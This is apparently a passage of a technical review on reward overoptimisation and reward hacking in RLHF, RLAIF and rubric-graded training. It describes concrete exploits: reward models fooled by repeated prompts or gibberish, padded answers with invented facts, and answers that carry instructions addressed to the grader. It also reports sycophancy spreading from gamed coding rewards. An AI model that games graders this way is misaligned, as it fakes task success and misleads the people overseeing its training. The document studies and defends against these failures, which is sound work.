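The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are examples of pessimistic scoring, which gives a response less credit when the evidence for its quality is weak. An unfamiliar kind of response therefore gets a high score only once there is data to support it. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough.

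Running five large reward models for every response takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for lighter ways to estimate uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate it from a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save compute. The members of an ensemble can share one large network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. Ensembles that differed in added weights resisted hacking better. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

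These methods all assume that disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested this assumption with two proxy reward models that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy, and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the proxies. Disagreement is therefore useful for catching strange responses, but penalising it on ordinary ones would mostly add noise.

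### Training on responses that fooled the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement to find a reward model's mistakes and then trained the reward model on them. They call the method Adv-RM. Its first stage trains a separate policy to attack the target reward model. If the target scores a response above the starting policy's average for the prompt, the attacking policy receives

target's score − λ × second reward model's score

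with λ around 10. Otherwise it receives the target's score minus a large constant. The attacking policy thus learns to write text that the target rates well and the second reward model rates very badly. The researchers keep only responses on which the two scores differ by an unusual amount. They pair each with an above-average response from the starting policy, label the ordinary response as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. No person needs to label the new pairs.

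The attacks exposed basic faults in three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave them to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges, who did not know which method had produced which response, confirmed that the attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. An older kind of attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded in at most 20% of cases.

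After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the conventional one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a lower risk of training going wrong. The full procedure took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Like an ensemble, it misses any bad response that both reward models rate highly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

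### New exploits after retraining

A developer who knows which faults to expect can write training examples that target them. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) created rejected responses with misleading features, such as a confident tone or invented citations, and trained graders to disregard those features. The graders became less biased and largely kept their general accuracy. *HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining. A scalar reward model computes its score by multiplying its internal state by a fixed vector. HARVE uses pairs of good and hacked responses to find the directions in the internal state associated with hacking, then removes the vector's components along those directions. In tests on eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning. Both methods require someone to have identified the faults first.

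Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested what happens when a policy trains against a reward model whose known faults have been corrected. Their policy wrote replies as a clinical counsellor, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. During training, the policy developed 20 undesirable habits, such as asking several questions at once. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The researchers then trained a new reward model on the original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones. Each new comparison ranked a highly rated reply with none of these habits above a reply with at least one.

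A fresh policy trained on the retrained counselling reward model still overoptimised, mostly through different habits. This qualifies the success of Adv-RM, where the attack failed after two rounds. That result showed only that one particular search could no longer find exploits, whereas Baldo and colleagues relied on ordinary training to find them. A standard accuracy test would have revealed little in either case. Accuracy rose from 78.48% to 78.61% for the counselling model, which policies could still exploit, and from 83.3% to 84.0% for Adv-RM, which was much harder to exploit.

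Baldo and colleagues conclude that the correction has to continue during training. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps and may add one new penalty for a habit that the reward model appears to reward. A smaller model checks every response against the current list and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each match. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the policy trained on the original reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 late in training. The policy trained with the penalties peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the same late period. A test on creative writing produced a similar pattern. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared in several responses, and it depends on two further AI graders to recognise them.

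*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds exploit detection into the scoring process. One policy searches for exploits of a frozen reward model while a second model, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal state. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses when the real policy trains. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, which is some evidence that different exploits leave similar traces in the reward model. Exploitation also transferred between domains, as a policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic even though it had not been rewarded for flattery.

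### Fresh labels as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to show people the policy's current output and retrain the reward model on their judgements, so that the data cover the responses the policy has moved towards. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived does not necessarily apply to this method, because their proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons without any information about the rewards.

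*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated iterated RLHF with a gold reward model in place of the human. Overoptimisation shrank with each round of labels, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and further rounds never eliminated the problem. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation. Continuing from the latest policy keeps everything it has learned, including any overoptimised behaviour.

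Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to do this when good judgement is scarce. Their basic loop is:

1. Train the policy against a weak AI grader until the expert's scores for its output begin to fall.
2. Stop, and collect written feedback from the expert on the policy's current output.
3. Use the feedback to improve the grader.
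4. Resume training.

They tested it in two settings, with a stronger Claude model standing in for the human expert. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 criticised them and scored them out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 received AI alignment research proposals and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both settings, the weak grader was the same model as the policy, prompted to grade.

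To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded responses. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this gain the other methods recovered. The weak grader alone recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these results relied on the expert, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the expert's score fell.

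### Updating the grader by prompt or by training

The less resource-intensive way to improve the grader was to rewrite its prompt. The expert model read ten graded responses alongside the weak grader's attempts to grade them, then wrote a rubric to help the weak grader match those grades. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 such rubrics, kept the three that produced scores closest to the expert's, and averaged the scores from those three. Every 50 training steps, they had the expert grade 100 new responses and updated the rubrics if the expert's average score had dropped significantly.

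The alternative method fine-tuned the grader on the expert's complete grading traces, which contain its criticism, its reasoning about the score and the score itself. It updated the grader at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall. The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the reduction in expert-graded responses compared with direct training on the expert's scores.

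| Training signal | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader, updated rubrics | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, less expert data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, more expert data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics helped a lot with stories, but for plans they did no better than the original prompt. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came from the first update. The expert spent most of their effort checking for overoptimisation and choosing between rubrics. Choosing the most informative responses for the expert to read made no clear difference. Fine-tuning took more effort at the start. Training on a small number of traces made the story grader agree less with the expert, so even the lightest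 version for stories began with 3,000 traces.

### Why written feedback and early stopping matter

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's score, without its written criticism, using as much data as the most heavily trained version. Each update brought the grader's scores back into line with the expert's, but policies overoptimised against it again within 200 steps. This grader neither learned from the expert's reasons nor wrote out its own before scoring, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. A further experiment suggests that most of the useful information is in the expert's reasons. Graders trained with the expert's criticism but not its scores recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as those trained with both.

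Overoptimisation was hard to reverse, which is why the rubric version checks for it so often. After the policy had trained against the original grader for 350 steps, new rubrics generally couldn't restore the grader's initial agreement with the expert. Later feedback was still valuable when Ye and Benton trained a new story policy from the beginning. Fine-tuned graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had only seen output from the original policy, did not. This fits the earlier finding that restarting from the original policy is the most robust option.

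They also looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be useful before training on it. If each step changes a response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then

change in expert reward ≈ η × average of (expert reward × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Because the advantages for each prompt average zero, the result is positive whenever the two graders' scores are positively correlated across responses to the same prompt. Among similar graders, those with a higher correlation did tend to train better policies. But the formula was too optimistic, and usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. It describes a single small step, and a policy that suddenly becomes incoherent or writes at enormous length can lose more in a few steps than the correlation suggests. Measuring the correlation reliably also takes about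 1,000 expert-graded responses.

The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A more basic limit is that the expert was a stronger model than the policy, and its scores also served as the gold reward. The experiments therefore test how much a small amount of expert supervision can achieve while the expert can still judge the work. They do not test supervision of work beyond the expert's ability to judge, since a policy that learned to exploit the expert's mistakes would have appeared to improve. Even with a stronger expert, there was a sign of this problem when Ye and Benton continued training directly on its scores. The policy's output became repetitive, and they had to decide by hand where to stop.

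## Replacing human labels with AI labels

Developers often use a language model in place of a human judge to save time and money, as Ye and Benton did in their experiments. *AI feedback* means preference labels or scores produced by a model instead of a person, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model can label pairs of responses to train a reward model, as human judges would, or it can score each response directly while the policy trains. Lambert describes how AI feedback spread from pairwise labels to automated evaluation and, more recently, to rewards based on rubrics.

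### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests and explains why, where their earlier models had often just refused to engage. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained one without any human labels for harmfulness. People wrote 16 short principles and a few worked examples, and the researchers kept human labels only for helpfulness. The procedure ran as follows:

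1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and instruct the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times per prompt.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
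6. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two responses as options A and B. Its probabilities for A and B become the preference label.
7. A reward model learns from these labels and the human helpfulness labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The model's criticism of this answer mentions privacy and the law, and the revised answer advises against the idea. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms themselves were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, revising without them worked about as well. Bai and colleagues kept them partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but this is a weak argument if the criticisms are often wrong.

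The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Labels that preserved the feedback model's uncertainty worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it usually settled on one option and gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label pushes the two scores towards a gap of 4.6 points, while a 60% label pushes them towards a gap of 0.4. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

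Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. After the imitation stage, the new model was still more harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but after reinforcement learning it was less harmful. This result doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the human-trained model was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on. The crowdworkers who supplied the older human labels were asked only to choose the more harmless response, which probably led them to reward evasion. Those who judged the final models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one.

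Training for too long also led to reward hacking, in which policies scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading the output.

### Eliciting a label and averaging out order

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show whether AI labels alone were an adequate replacement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The largest version labelled responses, and the smallest was the policy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies.

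The labelling prompt contained instructions, the text and two candidate responses, and ended with "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. In their best prompt for summaries, the model first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers then added to the prompt.

The order of the two summaries affected which one the model preferred. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers therefore queried every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a labeller gives response A an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the final label is 60%. A labeller that always favours the second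 response by the same amount produces a label of 50%, which expresses no preference. Averaging cancels a constant bias towards one position, but it can't show which response is better when the labeller's choice depended only on position.

### Win rates against human feedback

Human evaluators ranked the outputs without ties. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first-named policy. "Starting policy" means the model before reinforcement learning. The last column estimates the result if both responses had been equally long.

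| Task | Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI feedback vs starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human feedback vs starting policy | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI vs human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies | AI feedback vs starting policy | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | Human feedback vs starting policy | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | AI vs human feedback | 52% | 50% |

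AI feedback matched human feedback on both tasks, though in summarisation about half of each method's advantage over the starting policy came from writing longer summaries. For harmlessness, evaluators judged each response separately and rated 88% harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% from the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In summarisation, training on AI and human labels together did no better than training on human labels alone.

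They also tested *direct RLAIF*, which uses no reward model. Instead, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one and rescaled to between −1 and 1. For example, if the model puts 20% on a rating of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the average is 7.1 before rescaling. The grader isn't trained on a fixed set of old responses, so it can't become outdated as a reward model can, but it must run on every response. With the smallest PaLM 2 as grader, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time (65% after adjusting for length). With a reward model trained on labels from the same small model, the figure was 68% (59% adjusted).

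### Is the labeller just a better teacher?

A stronger model that labels responses passes on some of its ability to the policy through the labels. It could also simply write answers for the policy to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open-source projects used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. If the policy improves after training on those preferences, the gain might reflect the switch to a stronger model more than the switch from imitation to preference training.

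To separate the two, the researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several open models on them in different ways. One recipe used GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt as demonstrations. Another used demonstrations for only 10% of the prompts and GPT-4's preferences for the rest. A third used GPT-4's answers to every prompt, with no preference training. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older model. The researchers repeated the test with Claude as the judge.

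For most models first trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preference labels, preference training added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues added experiments with PPO in the peer-reviewed version and reached the same overall conclusion.

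The design favoured AI feedback in one respect, because the same model used the same prompt to label the training data and judge the results. It may also have favoured imitation, since language models tend to rate text like their own more highly and the imitating policies had learned to write like the judge. There were no human evaluators, so the win rates measure how often GPT-4 or Claude chose each policy's output, and human readers might have ranked the methods differently.

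Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to show why imitation can outperform preference training. The model has 100 possible responses. A teacher gives responses around the 80th percentile of quality, and a student gives responses around the 40th. If the student learns from perfectly accurate comparisons of its own responses, it improves but stays well below the teacher, because its samples contain almost nothing as good as the teacher's. Simply imitating the teacher brings the student closer to the teacher's level. They add that preference training could overtake imitation if the student's samples included responses better than the teacher's.

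Another experiment showed that the policy's ability to learn mattered more than which model's responses the labeller compared. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when it trained on labelled pairs containing its own responses, and 47.6% with pairs containing responses from the stronger Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71.1% with pairs containing its own responses and 68.5% with pairs containing Llama's.

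Lee's earlier results rule out the strongest form of the objection, that AI feedback works only by transferring ability from a stronger model. In one test, the labeller was the same size as the policy and still produced the 68% win rate for summaries. For helpful replies, the same version of the model served as both direct grader and starting policy, and the trained policy beat the starting one 66% of the time. But Lee and colleagues never trained a policy to imitate the large labeller's answers, so they did not test Sharma's main comparison. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can improve by training on its own judgements while a developer with access to a stronger model may still gain as much by copying its answers.

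The objection also does not apply to human feedback, as Sharma and colleagues point out. People often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, as Leike and colleagues assumed. For a language model, however, comparing two long answers can take more computation than writing one, and there is some evidence that models are better at writing answers than at judging them.

### Agreement, preference and correctness

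Reports that AI feedback works as well as human feedback can mean that the AI's labels agree with people's, that people like a policy trained on AI labels as much as one trained on human labels, or that the AI's labels are correct. Each of these can be true without the others.

Lee and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same summary as the human rater in 78.0% of pairs, and the smallest in 62.7%. Human raters are thought to agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time on this dataset. The comparison probably favours the AI, because the researchers used only pairs on which the human rater had been confident. Human labels also depend on how researchers collect them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), rating two responses separately contradicted ranking them directly in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI.

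AI graders agree less with humans on specialised work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges agreed with the majority of experts on 50.0% to 75.3% of paired research plans. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best ready-made reward models predicted scientists' preferences barely better than chance.

Win rates indicate whether people like the trained policy, and they do not simply follow how well the labels or reward model agree with human preferences. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 5 percentage points for summaries and 8 for helpful replies, yet the policies did equally well. The smallest labeller agreed with people far less often than the largest, but the policy trained with its labels had a win rate over the starting policy only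 3 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is possibly because many of the smallest labeller's errors came from favouring the response in one position, and averaging turned these errors into near-even labels that have little effect on the reward model.

Neither high agreement with human raters nor low measured bias establishes that an AI labeller is correct. Suppose human raters pick the more accurate of two responses 80% of the time. A labeller that is always right will agree with them on 80% of pairs, while one that makes the same choices as the raters, including their mistakes, will agree on 100%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any departure of the AI's preference probabilities from people's, which makes the labeller that is always right biased. This definition suits questions of taste, where people's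 preferences are the target, but it is the wrong standard for factual claims that the raters could not check.

*HRLAIF* (2024) describes a policy that users found less satisfactory overall after ordinary AI feedback, because the labeller could not check every detail of a response. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, summarises the problem as greater harmlessness with a loss of correctness in some cases. *HRLAIF* addressed this by verifying the answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions before labelling preferences, which works only for questions whose answers can be checked. Lee and colleagues noticed that some summaries from the human-feedback policy invented details, such as the age of a post's author, where the AI-feedback policy did not. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, they found no significant difference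 in accuracy between the two policies.

### What written principles settle

The standard defined by tens of thousands of preference labels isn't written down, so nobody can read it. Bai and colleagues argue that developers of a general AI system always choose some set of principles, even if these stay hidden or implicit, and that writing them down lets people inspect the choice. Developers can also change the written principles and have an AI relabel the data, without hiring new raters. However, a flawed principle could distort every label in the same direction.

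Anthropic still trains its models this way, with a much longer text. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is in the public domain, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at more than 35,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. The announcement also describes the approach as having changed significantly since Anthropic first used it on Claude in 2023.

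Publishing the principles doesn't settle how a model will apply them. One of the 2022 principles favoured the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The labelling model has to infer what such a person would say and resolve any conflict between politeness and ethics. Bai and colleagues describe their reward model as a distillation of a language model's interpretations of the principles. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) leaves the most to interpretation, with a standard as brief as "best for humanity". The labeller first answers the prompt, then criticises the candidate responses using its own answer as the reference. The resulting policies did well on benchmarks, but the labeller supplied almost all the specifics of the standard.

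The choice of labeller matters even when the instructions stay the same. In *TIGER* (2026), a study of how to rank research ideas, a reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 9 percentage points more accurately than one trained on the ratings of another model, Terra. A longer constitution can resolve more cases in advance, but Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, described Claude's new constitution as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, which leaves more to the model's judgement outside a few absolute prohibitions. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the labels as well as the constitution to know what the training rewards.

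## Grading by rubric, and how trained models exploit it

A rubric usually lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every conversation. Developers use rubrics to train models on medical advice, scientific explanation and other work that no program can check. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubrics attractive partly because people can see which criteria produced a score and developers can choose which aspects of quality to reward. But the score is still a proxy reward, and policies learn to raise it without writing better answers.

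### From criteria to a reward

The grader reads a response and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and a response earns the absolute value of that weight for each fault it avoids. With or without negative weights, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO or another algorithm trains on it like any other score.

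Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen helps with a cold, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer says that ibuprofen can ease fever and aches (weight 5).
- It names at least three side effects (weight 3).
- It advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms persist (weight 2).

A two-sentence answer that covers the first point accurately earns 5/10, or 0.5. If the policy adds a list of eight side effects, two of them invented, and a stock sentence about doctors, the reward rises to 1. If the rubric also has a fourth criterion, with a weight of 5, that the answer contains no false medical claims, both answers earn 10/15, so the policy neither gains nor loses by padding. But if the grader overlooks the invented side effects, the padded answer gets full marks again.

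The reward can therefore mislead in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may mark every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### A weak grader and a panel of stronger ones

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers, marked the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the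 panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, where it wrongly gave credit on 20% of all criteria and wrongly denied credit on only 4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the policy's responses to 300 test prompts for criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

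| Field | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria were, in the panel's unanimous view, not met by the response. The rise in this share is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because a generous grader will make some of these errors whatever the policy has learned. A criterion can also become newly credited because the policy's responses and the grader's marks vary from one check to the next.

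The policy did improve at first. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores they list imply about 19%. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 at step 450.

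Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader just as much. In medicine, their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although they earned higher rewards from the panel. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation.

The panel consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per field. On a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, as high as the panel, so some of the 15–28% in the right-hand column may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two graders were only about five points apart on a fixed set of responses, but policies could exploit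 them to very different degrees. The experiment used one training run per setting, so the exact rates could change with another random seed.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

For each criterion that the training grader credited and the whole panel rejected, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and described in one sentence why the training grader had erred. A smaller model then sorted the 53,447 cases into three kinds of almost equal size:

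- *Partly met criteria* (36%). The criterion has several parts and the grader accepts some of them. A response that names two symptoms gets credit for naming three.
- *Implied content* (35%). The grader credits a claim that the response never makes but that a reader could infer, or a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The response covers the right topic, or a related concept, but not the specific point in the criterion.

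GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect limitations of rubric grading in general rather than weaknesses of one model. The grading prompt already said to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to eliminate credit for partly met criteria.

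### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Tracking the exploitation rate requires three leading models to mark every response, which is too expensive for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no grader, the *self-internalisation gap*. It compares the way the policy answers with the rubric in front of it and the way it answers without:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions.
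2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The gap with its sign reversed is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence between the two ways of answering.

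Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and in every run its best value came within 100 training steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak grader, the training reward did not show when the panel's reward had peaked, because it was still at or near its own highest point when training ended. The method works because the policy already writes answers that the panel rates much higher when the rubric is in its prompt. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak grader never raised the second score above 0.38.

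The practical benefit in these runs was small. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward relative to the best stopping point, while stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap also can't be used to detect faults that the rubric omits, because it is measured against the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric.

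### Faults the rubric leaves out

To look for such faults, the researchers compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. The three panel members judged each pair of answers in two ways. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The second comparison also produced ratings from 1 to 7:

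| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better training grader reduced the drop in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

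Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding what an answer includes. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, since a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Over training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

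These figures show that the changes occurred together, but they don't prove that the imbalance caused the loss of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding penalties would prevent it. The comparison without a rubric was also not fully neutral, because its prompt included a rating of conciseness and an instruction to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. A reader who wants a thorough answer and can spot the errors might disagree with the panel about which version is better. For medical advice, where readers often can't spot them, the panel's preference seems reasonable.

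### Which loophole a policy finds first

Mahmoud and colleagues identified exploits after the policy had found them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict them. Their graders compared a mathematical answer with a reference solution instead of using a rubric, but the argument applies to any grader. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. They call the expected number of such events per training step the pattern's *exposure*:

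exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × the grader's false-positive rate for it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that appears 1% of the time and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern first, even though the second is more likely to pass when it appears.

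The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven graders and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the grader. The untrained policy produced these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, an exposure below 0.03 even for a grader that accepts them all. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of imitation training, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages between runs so that a pattern's frequency would not depend on how readily graders accepted it.

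Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. Six further runs each had two added patterns, chosen so that ranking them by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by either false-positive rate or frequency. In all six, the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a pattern takes hold after being rewarded a certain number of times.

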